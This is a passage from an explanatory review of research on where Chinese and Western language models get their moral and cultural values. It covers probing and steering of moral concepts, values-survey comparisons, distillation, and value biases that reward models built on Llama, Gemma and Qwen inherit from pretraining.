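W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group's. σ is the typical spread within a group. For example, if care posts average 5 and the others average 4, and both distributions have the same shape and a spread of 2, then W₁ is 1 and the separability is 0.5. Dividing by the spread makes models easier to compare, because raw activations are far larger in some than in others. The researchers report the layer with the highest separability,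 ignoring layers where the care posts score lower than the others.

### The same concepts in every base

All seven base models separated moral from non-moral posts on all five foundations, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average, 0.59, which means a random moral post outscores a random non-moral one about 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. The structure is real but too weak to sort individual posts reliably. Authority was generally the clearest foundation and loyalty the weakest.

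The lowest values are somewhat suspect because each is the best of dozens of layers, chosen after discarding those that point the wrong way. This method will produce a positive number even for a direction that carries little information. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a third of the layers pointed the wrong way on average, and loyalty stayed near zero throughout the late layers.

Other evidence supports the general finding. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applied simple classifiers to the activations of a 1B OLMo model throughout its early pretraining. After 1,000 training steps, a classifier could already identify sentences containing a morally loaded word ("betrayed" instead of "greeted") with 76% accuracy, which later levelled off near 97%. Moral distinctions that depend on combining several words took around 5,000 steps to appear.

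The base models and their chat versions also arrange the moral foundations in similar ways. Loyalty and authority lie close together in all 14 models that Yu and colleagues tested. Sanctity stands apart in 12 of the models, and fairness lies closer to authority than to care in 12. The theory predicts only the closeness of loyalty and authority, so Chinese and Western models depart from it in much the same way. Overlap in the web text they were trained on is a plausible cause. But all the models also processed the same English stories and posts, and any oddity in that material could make them look alike.

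The details depend on the method. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined three OLMo base models and found that care and sanctity paired most consistently, whereas Yu and colleagues found sanctity on its own. Neither study found the theory's two groups, but Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have reached the usual level of significance whatever the data showed.

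Models can also arrange moral concepts in the same way but differ in the content of those concepts. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into many narrower features, and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activated each feature most. In the Llama-3.1-8B base, two of the features linked to sanctity responded to text about Christian moral education for children. In a model trained on more Chinese text, the sanctity features might respond to different topics. Yu and colleagues could not check this for Qwen2.5 because they had suitable autoencoders only for its 7B chat version, not for any of its base models.

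### What tuning did to each family

To measure the effect of post-training, Yu and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at the layer where the base had scored highest. The score for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the score for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores for all five foundations fell, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Scores in the larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3 changed less and mostly fell, and no score in Llama-3.1-70B changed by more than 0.14.

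All four Chinese pairs come from Alibaba, so the apparent pattern, in which Western tuning sharpens moral concepts and Chinese tuning blurs them, may be specific to one company. The method is also biased towards finding declines. The researchers picked each layer because the base model did unusually well there, so the chat version would tend to score lower at that layer even if tuning had changed nothing important. This makes the increases in Llama and Mistral more convincing than the decreases in Qwen. When each version is measured at its own best layer, the Qwen2.5 chat models score lower than their bases or about the same, which still supports a decline, but more weakly.

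Tuning also made the directions more consistent in Llama. The share of layers pointing the wrong way fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

The researchers then used a technique called steering to test whether these directions affect the models' answers. They added a multiple of each direction to the activations while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the multiple. Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to steering, but it made Llama-3.1-8B about 3.5 times more responsive and Mistral-7B about 20 times more.

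Unlike measuring activations, steering requires the base model to fill in a questionnaire. The scores use only the relative probabilities of the five permitted ratings, and the Mistral base model that Bladon and Bent tested put almost no probability on permitted answers. Some of Mistral's twentyfold increase may therefore come from learning to answer questionnaires.

### Recognising a distinction without taking a side

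The authority direction separates texts that involve authority from texts that don't, so its strength doesn't show whether the model favors the people in charge or the people defying them. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that pushing along their care direction changes how much a response is about care, but not whether the model ranks care above authority.

A government censor and a dissident both need a clear concept of subversion, and so does a model that predicts the writing of both. Any competent base model from either country probably has these concepts, so finding them in all seven base models is weak evidence about which values those models favour.

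Reblitz-Richardson goes further and claims that the OLMo base models represent moral dilemmas as tension, "not a pre-resolved judgment". In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. But the classifiers in that experiment were trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they could not have detected a judgement in favour of the nurse or the protocol, even if the model had one.

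*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of preference. It distinguishes descriptive representations (this ice cream is cold) from evaluative ones (this ice cream is good). An evaluative representation should predict the model's choices, change when the model's evaluation changes, and alter those choices when researchers manipulate it.

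In one study, two post-trained models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, chose between pairs of tasks, and a direction in each model's activations predicted the choices. In Gemma, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower along this direction than harmless ones on the same topics. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the same harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher than the harmless ones, so the content of the tasks alone can't explain the reversal. Steering Gemma along the direction changed how often it chose a given task from about 1% to 99%, but the same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen.

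This result also makes it less clear that a base model has values of its own. A base model continues text by many kinds of writers, and its evaluations may change with the writer that the prompt implies. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default, so it could greatly change a model's apparent values while barely changing its moral concepts.

A similar pattern seems to appear in OLMo-2-32B. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compared four of its checkpoints, from the base to the final chat model. The direction for valence (how good or bad something is) hardly changed after pretraining, but the model became much more likely to choose in line with it during preference tuning (DPO). This tuning apparently connected an existing concept to the model's choices. If Alibaba's tuning did the same, a Qwen base and its chat version could have nearly identical moral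 concepts and still choose differently.

Chat models do agree on some values. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) had models rate acts from very wrong to very virtuous, and the ratings of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with those of English-speaking participants. The acts included donating a kidney to a stranger and selling fake cancer medicine, which people in China and the United States would presumably judge alike. Differences are more likely where good things conflict. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that released models differ in the moral foundations they rely on, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in word preferences to the Llama and Gemma base models.

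### Qwen2.5-32B when values conflict

An exploratory appendix to *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after tuning. The paper uses 36 scenarios that make models choose between values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. In one, a country plans a project that would secure its regional dominance but devastate its neighbours' environment. This sets power against universalism, Schwartz's term for concern for all people and for nature. The models answered in their own words, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed the two values.

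Both the base model and the chat version expressed a value more when given the role of someone who supports it, and less when given the role of an opponent. Since the base model already did this, adapting to context in this way doesn't require post-training.

The researchers also asked both versions to discuss the downsides of each value, and GPT-4o rated the attitude in each answer from −2 (rejection) to +2 (strong defence). The base version averaged −0.67 on power and +0.15 on universalism, while the chat version averaged −1.35 and +0.58. Tuning kept universalism above power and widened the gap from 0.82 to 1.93. In the main study, all ten released models, six Chinese and four American, criticised power but did not turn against universalism when given the same kind of prompt. The Qwen2.5 base showed a weak form of this preference, which current chat models from both countries share. The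 preference may not have come from ordinary web text, because Alibaba reportedly included answers from earlier Qwen chat models in Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

The pressure test produced the largest differences. Models were told that there was an emergency and that they had to choose option A or option B immediately, without compromise. The table shows how much each value's priority changed compared with the ordinary version of the scenarios.

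| Value | Likely option | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | A | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | A | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | B | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | B | −1.87 | +0.07 |

Position bias may explain the base model's choice of power in a crisis better than a real preference for power that tuning restrains. In the paper's list of value pairs, power, achievement, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism always come first, and in its sample scenario power is option A. If the pressure prompts keep that order, a base model that tends to pick A would raise the first three values in the table and lower the last two, which is what happened. The ordinary scenarios have no lettered options, so the bias would appear only under pressure. Running the test again with the options swapped would settle whether position bias is the cause.

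Zhang and colleagues describe their comparison as preliminary because it covers a single model family. Without base and tuned versions of a Western model, it can't show whether the effect of Alibaba's tuning on Qwen is unusual or typical of most developers' tuning. They also checked GPT-4o's scores against human ratings only on answers from released models, so its scores for the base model's less orderly text are less certain. Running the scenarios on both versions of Llama-3.1-70B or another Western model alongside Qwen, and in Chinese as well as English, would be more informative.

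## Why Chinese chat models answer values surveys like Americans

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese chat models answer general moral questions more like people in the United States than like people in China. This includes Qwen 2.5's chat version, even though it sides strongly with China in disputes between countries. They tested only released models, so their results can't show whether the similarity to Americans came from pretraining, post-training or text copied from American models.

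### The size of the American skew

Haslett and colleagues gave two questionnaires to ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, and ten from American companies, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, for example that children should learn loyalty to their country. The statements cover care, loyalty, authority, purity and two kinds of fairness, equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). The other questionnaire consists of 19 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, in which respondents rate how justifiable acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on the first questionnaire, and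 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants on the second.

Each model answered every item 20 times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then rescaled each respondent's ratings to average zero and computed the cosine similarity between every model and every person, which for such ratings equals the correlation. It is 1 when two respondents give the same pattern of answers and 0 when their patterns are unrelated. A model that rates every item as less justifiable than Americans do can still score 1, so the measure compares priorities and ignores overall strictness.

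On the World Values Survey items, the models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese participants, by 0.30 on average. This gap was about a tenth smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the moral foundations questionnaire the gap was 0.175, and the developer's country had no detectable effect.

The researchers also varied the language of the prompt and told some models that they were from China or the United States. The table converts the regression coefficients into changes in the gap.

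| | World Values Survey items | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in favour of Americans | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Change from English to Chinese prompts | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Change from an American to a Chinese persona | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Change from an American to a Chinese developer | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The average gap is roughly midway between the American and Chinese settings, so moving from the average to the Chinese setting produces only about half of each change. On these figures, a Chinese model told in Chinese that it is Chinese would still be closer to Americans, by roughly 0.2 on the World Values Survey items and 0.14 on moral foundations. Language and persona each matter several times more than who built the model.

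### How American the answers are

Part of the gap on moral foundations may exist because Americans agree more with one another, rather than because the models favour American values. When members of a group agree more, almost any sensible set of answers fits them better. This could explain why even the average of the Chinese participants' own ratings was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Each of the 20 models leaned further towards Americans than that average did, so the skew is real, but 0.175 overstates it. The World Values Survey items don't have this problem, since the Chinese average fits Chinese individuals better there.

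The survey comparison's main analysis covers 15 models. It excludes five others, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, because they refused at least one item in all 20 attempts. More models answered when the prompt gave them a nationality, and the skew remained.

A few subjects account for much of the difference. Removing the care statements closes about a third of the gap on moral foundations, because Americans and models rate care highly while Chinese participants give it only average ratings. No single item in the World Values Survey matters as much. Homosexuality has the largest effect, at about a tenth of the gap, followed by corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits without entitlement. Chinese participants found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and the other two more justifiable. The models answered more like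 the Americans, and Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

Haslett and colleagues note that several of these answers fit a liberal outlook. Since they compared only two countries, a model that answered like a liberal Swede would probably have counted as American too. Their results show that the models are closer to the average American than to the average Chinese person, but not that they share American values.

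The developer's country is a poor guide to how unusual a model's answers are. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Some Chinese and American models were about equally far from the worldwide human average: 0.92 for DeepSeek's chat model, 0.95 for Kimi K2 and GPT-4o, and 0.97 for GPT-5. All four had the same top value, stimulation (novelty and excitement). Distances also varied within each country, with ByteDance's Doubao at 0.54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.51.

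Zhang and colleagues had five language models vote on which values each survey item measures. All five assigned the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz's list includes benevolence, or concern for people close to oneself, which seems a much better fit. A high score for "stimulation" may therefore not reflect a taste for excitement, but the distances between people and models are still meaningful because both were scored the same way.

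### Qwen and Llama pairs in the 106-model study

Unlike Haslett and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues included base models. They put 242 survey items to each model in 625 invented situations, which varied the economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy in the prompt, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. To separate the influences on a model's values, they specify a regression for each of the ten values, using answers to prompts without any of these situations:

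value score = β₀ + β₁ · log(size) + β₂ · tuned + β₃ · family + error

Here "size" is the number of weights, "tuned" is 0 for a base model and 1 for a post-trained one, and "family" identifies the model series, such as Qwen or Llama. The coefficient β₂ would be the average effect of post-training. The paper doesn't report any of the estimated coefficients.

Even with the coefficients, this regression could not show where the differences between families come from, because it gives post-training the same effect in every family. For a Qwen and a Llama model of equal size, the predicted gap is the difference between their family coefficients, whether the base versions or the chat versions are compared. The regression therefore assumes that post-training adds nothing to the gap. An extra term, β₄ · tuned · family, would remove this assumption by letting the effect of post-training differ between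 families.

Zhang and colleagues also compare matched pairs of base and tuned models. They report that tuning moved Qwen's values almost straight towards the human reference point, while it moved early Llama models' values away from it, though less so by Llama 3.1. The distances in their appendix don't clearly support either claim. Tuning moved nine of the 18 Qwen pairs closer to the reference and nine further away, and the average distance rose slightly, from 4.3 to 4.5. The larger Qwen3 models fit the claim about Qwen better. The 8B version's distance, for example, fell from 5.6 to 1.8, while the 0.6B version's rose from 2.4 to 10.6.

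Among the six Llama pairs, two moved closer and four moved away. Both Llama 2 models shifted by less than 0.2, whereas Llama 3.1 8B moved from 1.7 to 7.7, the largest change of the six. This is the opposite of the reported trend. All these distances are rough because they come from a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which keeps similar points together but can distort longer distances.

The base scores may also contain position bias, for which the paper describes no correction.

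The choice of reference point matters most when testing for an American skew. Zhang and colleagues measured distance to the average of survey respondents worldwide. A Qwen model that moves towards that average could be moving closer to Americans, to Chinese people or to both. The survey records each respondent's country, so researchers could test the skew much more directly by using the same data to calculate every matched pair's distance to the Chinese and American averages.

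### Custom against personal preference

If tuning pushed Chinese models towards American individualism, it should make them more likely to put a person's wishes above local custom. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested this trade-off with 318,720 scenarios. In one, a dinner guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, although guests there often wait for the host. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

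The table gives the tuned models' rates under the plain prompt and the direction in which each had moved from its base version.

| Model | Developer's country | Allows the preference | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 33.1% | Largest rise |
| DeepSeek 7B | China | 16.0% | Fall |
| Qwen3 4B | China | 13.6% | Slight rise |
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 2.1% | Fall |
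| Mistral 7B | France | 0.02% | Largest fall |

Llama and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini (35.8%) are more permissive than both Chinese models, which fits the usual contrast between Western individualism and Chinese collectivism, but OLMo and Mistral don't fit it. Post-training did not produce a common outlook on this question, and the direction of its effect did not consistently follow a model's country of origin. It moved one Chinese and one American model towards personal preference, and one Chinese, one American and one French model towards custom.

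The falls are less certain than the rises. The researchers put the two options in random order, so a base model that always picked the first would allow the preference about half the time. Learning to answer the question could then look like a move towards custom. This can't explain the results for Llama and Qwen, whose base versions must have started below 33% and 14%. The DeepSeek result is especially doubtful, because small DeepSeek models from the same family failed Bladon and Bent's consistency check.

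Borah and colleagues suggest that developers' stated aims may explain the differences. Meta says it tuned Llama with human feedback for helpfulness, which could teach a model to treat a stated preference as something to satisfy. Mistral mentions little beyond instruction tuning. The researchers present this as a correlation, and establishing a cause would require the tuning data. Their human comparison group also included no Chinese participants, so the study can't show whether Qwen's slight rise brought it closer to Americans or to Chinese people.

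### What each explanation predicts

Haslett and colleagues propose several reasons for the American skew and acknowledge that they are speculating. The models may have learned it from English web text, acquired it through similar tuning, or copied it from American models (distillation). These explanations could all be true, but they imply different results for base models.

| Explanation | Chinese base model | Chinese chat model | Further sign |
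|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | Already closer to Americans | Much like its base | Weaker skew in bases trained on more Chinese text |
| Similar tuning | Little skew | Closer to Americans | Similar shifts in both countries' models |
| Distillation in post-training | Little skew | Closer to Americans | Answers match one teacher's quirks |
| Distillation in pretraining | Already closer to Americans | Much like its base | Same quirks, and less skew in bases from before chatbots |

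None of these studies compares a Chinese base model's answers with those of Chinese and American respondents, so the predictions in the second column are largely untested. The evidence on the other predictions is indirect.

### English text and the case of Llama 3

About half of the text on the web is in English, according to figures Haslett and colleagues cite from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Developers need as much text as they can get, so English speakers' attitudes could easily dominate what a model learns, even one built in China.

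An early comparison of base and tuned models fits this account, though only for an American model. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) gave models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike when a friend has cooked it. GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas and listed the values behind each choice. All six released models favoured self-expression over survival (economic and physical security), as English-speaking countries do in the World Values Survey.

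Chiu and colleagues then tried three base models, but two couldn't do the task. Llama-2-70B chose "Action 1" in all 30 test dilemmas, and Mixtral-8x7B repeated the prompt. Llama-3-70B could do it once the researchers put worked examples in its prompt. Its net preference for traditional values was 3.64% before tuning and 0.08% after, while the other three cultural measures hardly changed. Tuning changed emotional values more, shifting them toward joy and optimism and away from sadness.

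The researchers concluded that post-training had little influence on Llama 3's cultural preferences. Their evidence is weak by current standards, because the base model received examples that the post-trained model didn't, and GPT-4's biases may have shaped both the dilemmas and the labels. If the result holds, Llama 3's Western preferences were mostly present before post-training. It is harder to say whether the same is true of a model that Chinese engineers trained on a different mixture of text.

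The base version of Qwen2.5-32B already put universalism above power, so this preference might come from pretraining, though its pretraining data probably included assistant-style text.

The direction of the answers is also hard to explain by English text alone. The English-language web contains a great deal of writing by people who condemn homosexuality or defend corporal punishment, so a model that simply absorbed it would not obviously give liberal answers. It is even less clear why Chinese models would be slightly more liberal than American ones on homosexuality. Chinese prompts weaken the skew, as one would expect if it came from English text, but tuning done mostly in English could produce the same pattern.

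### Similar tuning

Developers commonly tune models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Haslett and colleagues argue that training for harmlessness could directly raise a model's ratings of care, since avoiding harm is close to what the care statements describe. This effect would account for about a third of the gap on moral foundations. The explanation works less well for casual sex or divorce, where calling something harmful or harmless already requires a moral view.

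Some evidence from base and tuned versions of the same model is consistent with tuning having a common effect on Chinese and American models. Released models from both countries prefer universalism to power, and tuning strengthened that preference in Qwen2.5-32B. The results on custom and personal preference are evidence against a common effect. Tuning also sharpened the concept of care in Llama-3.1-8B but blurred it in Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker evidence against one. A fair test would give the care statements and the questions about sex, divorce and punishment to the base and tuned versions of several Chinese and American models.

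Tuning could also have made Chinese and American models answer differently, because Chinese rules have required generative AI to reflect "socialist core values" since 2023. Haslett and colleagues still found an American skew in the Chinese models, which suggests that whatever developers do to comply has little effect on answers about divorce or care. It may well have more effect on answers about politics.

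### Distillation: allegations and measurements

Distillation can spread values. In the controlled experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues, small models picked up their teachers' political leanings from answers that contained no opinions. It is unclear how much text from American models the Chinese models were trained on, or whether it changed their survey answers.

Haslett and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence, both about DeepSeek: OpenAI's allegation that the company used training data distilled from GPT models, and anecdotal reports of a DeepSeek model identifying itself as GPT-4. Neither measures the amount of copied text or its effect on values. The mistaken identity is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because ordinary web crawls include conversations in which ChatGPT gives its name. If DeepSeek did collect GPT outputs on purpose, it may have mainly wanted mathematics and code.

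Comparing answers item by item would be a better test. Suppose GPT-4.1 is unusually tolerant of one act and unusually strict about another, compared with both Americans and other American models. A Chinese model that shares both oddities would plausibly have been trained on GPT's outputs, while one that shares only the general liberal pattern could have acquired it in many ways. Haslett and colleagues' data, with 20 models answering up to 55 items each, might be enough for a first attempt. A positive result would still not explain why GPT leans towards American answers, for which English text and tuning would again be the obvious candidates.

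Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text for later ones. None of that text came directly from an American model, but if an early Qwen model had picked up American answers from any source, later Qwen base models could have learned them during pretraining.

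## Reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen

A language model can also pick up values from the reward model that scores its answers during preference tuning, and that reward model began as a language model itself. To build one, a developer usually takes a chat model and replaces its final layer, which assigns probabilities to tokens, with one that outputs a single score. Training on pairs of answers then follows the Bradley-Terry rule, which turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

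probability that y⁺ is better than y⁻ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻))

If the two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that annotators prefer the first is 73%. Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability for the answers annotators preferred.

The training pairs only constrain the scores of similar answers. Few annotators compare freedom with love, so the score for either word probably depends a good deal on what the underlying language model had already learned. The developer can use the reward model to tune any language model, including one from another country. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned the same Llama-based model with 17 reward models in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. The reward models that were better at recognising culturally appropriate answers produced tuned models that scored higher on cultural tests (r²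 above 0.6). A reward model's strengths can therefore pass to the model it tunes, and its values might too.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 series and four on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data, yet the first gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the second to variants of "Freedom".

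Much the same team then measured this difference more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They wrote 27 prompts about the best thing and 27 about the worst, varying the adjective, the scope ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a single word. Scoring the full vocabulary on all 54 prompts would have taken too much computing, so they scored nouns from a dictionary that psychologists compiled. It labels words as relating to agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") or communion (relationships, such as "friends" and "love").

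On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, which shows that the scores depend on the question as well as the words. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the typical spread) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random ranking from the group that ranked the words higher would exceed one from the other group about 61% of the time.

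The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models is smaller than "Freedom" against "Love" suggests. On average, both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The team also tested words for the five moral foundations, with less convincing results. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher as answers about the best thing and lower as answers about the worst, as expected if they really preferred care. But they ranked authority, loyalty and sanctity words higher on both kinds of prompt. A model that does this with "loyalty" may simply score the word highly whatever the prompt. The 2025 study found that reward models overvalue common tokens, so differences in how often words occur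 in the pretraining text could be part of the reason.

### The reward that would turn one model into another

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models they are built on. The researchers checked the instruct and pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. They ranked the nouns by the log-probability that each model gave them as answers. In the instruct versions, Llama favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion. The pretrained versions showed the same split, which again reversed on the negative prompts. This is the study's most direct evidence that the difference began before post-training.

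They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the objective that trades reward against drift from a reference model, has a known best solution:

π(o | q) = π_ref(o | q) · exp(R(q, o) / β) / Z(q)

Here Z(q) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Solving for R gives

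R(q, o) = β · log[π(o | q) / π_ref(o | q)] + c(q)

where c(q) is the same for every answer to a question. Any two models can take the places of π and π_ref, even if neither developer ever used the other's model. With Llama as π and Gemma as π_ref, this implicit reward measures how much more probable an answer is in Llama than in Gemma. It is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

The raw formula works badly because tiny probabilities can produce huge ratios. Suppose Llama gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a million and Gemma gives it one in a trillion, so the log ratio is 13.8. An answer with a probability of 60% in Llama and 20% in Gemma gets only 1.1, although it makes a far more visible difference to what the models write. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The code then scores 0.000007 and the answer 0.44.

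To test the weighted score, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words such as "obedience" and "duty", then compared it with the original. The score identified all ten words. When they compared the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored furthest towards Llama (+0.50) and "Love" scored furthest towards Gemma (−0.39), apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 and three Gemma 2 instruct models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The 21 results overlap heavily because they come from ten models in two families, but they rule out the possibility that the difference is a quirk of one small model.

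The list also shows a weakness of single-token answers. The tokens that most favoured Llama included "That", "Un" and "Har", which are presumably the beginnings of longer answers. If "Un" begins "Unity" and "Har" begins "Harmony", two of Llama's top answers concern communion. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring multi-token answers and found similar patterns, so this problem is less serious for the reward models.

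### Identical preference data

The ten public reward models differ in their training data as well as their bases, so the researchers trained their own from the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and preference data for both. One dataset had about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, a Chinese AI company. The others were samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

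In the Skywork run, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the start of training. The Gemma-based model gradually raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The gap narrowed over the first few thousand steps and stabilised about a third of the way through training, but it did not close.

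More data reduced the final gap, and about 100,000 pairs nearly removed it. Developers can easily get that much, since the full Unified Feedback collection has around 850,000 pairs, so this bias looks less durable than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and may have limited how far the models could move from their starting points. Two publicly released reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the bias too.

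In an exploratory appendix, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have widened. Even the largest data set did not close it. This could mean that Qwen's communion bias is unusually durable, but the evidence comes from one small model and one prompt.

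The tokens that the reward models scored highest after Skywork training need to be interpreted with more caution. For the Qwen-based model, they were "ERCHANTABILITY", "Create", "Learning", "help" and "Creators". The first is a piece of "MERCHANTABILITY", which standard software licences print in capitals. The Llama-based model's top five included "groot" and "LOVE". The bias measure compares typical ranks across the word lists, so it doesn't predict which answer scores highest. During tuning, though, the KL penalty would make a licence fragment an unlikely reply.

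### Qwen and Llama on a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tested whether differences between Qwen and Llama persist when the language models themselves go through preference tuning. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference data sets with each of two methods, DPO and PPO (a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model), for a total of eight combinations.

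The test was about tact. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model picks one of eight replies, made up of four descriptive words and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose something indirect, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted a model from psychology in which the speaker gives each reply a total value:

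U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf is how well the reply conveys the true opinion, U_soc is how good it makes the listener feel, and U_pre is how well it presents the speaker as balancing honesty and kindness in a certain way. The weights ω, inferred from the replies, describe how the model trades these off.

Qwen put more weight on information and less on presentation than Llama did, with both data sets and both methods. It also generally ended up with a somewhat lower social weight. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information, while HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, led to a higher social weight. The data affected both models, but differences between them remained.

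The one exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that each speaker tries to project, which the researchers estimated on a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty). Under PPO, both models ended near 0.7 whatever the data, whereas under DPO Qwen went almost to 1. The PPO runs used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, to tune both models. ArmoRM's Llama base might have contributed to the convergence, but testing that would require repeating the runs with a Qwen-based reward model trained on the same data.

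Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model and pretraining data may matter more than the feedback data or the tuning method. Their experiment supports only part of this, because the models they call base are instruct versions, so the initial gap between them includes the effects of Alibaba's and Meta's post-training. They also fine-tuned all the models on the preferred answers before preference tuning, which they acknowledge may have reduced the differences.

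Studies that follow training from an earlier point have mixed results. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining text included more positive discussion of AI stayed better aligned than the baselines after identical post-training, including DPO on 270,000 pairs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. But *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found large changes in a 7B Olmo 3 model's values during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Safety-related values rose in the first stage and fell in the second.

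*Value Drifts* (2025) found that preference optimisation on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the data sets used in the cake experiment, hardly changed the stances a Llama model had acquired in supervised fine-tuning. A difference that survives preference tuning may therefore come from supervised fine-tuning, which can override a base model's stances, rather than from pretraining.

### Three families and two countries

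Compared with reward models built on Llama, those built on Gemma and Qwen both lean toward communion and away from agency. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so this pattern doesn't fit the explanation that a comparison of Llama and Qwen alone might suggest, that American individualism favors agency and Chinese collectivism favors communion. Developers choose their own mixtures of web pages, code and books, and those choices can make two American models differ. A national difference would have to stand out from the variation within each country, and one Chinese model family can't show how much Chinese models vary.

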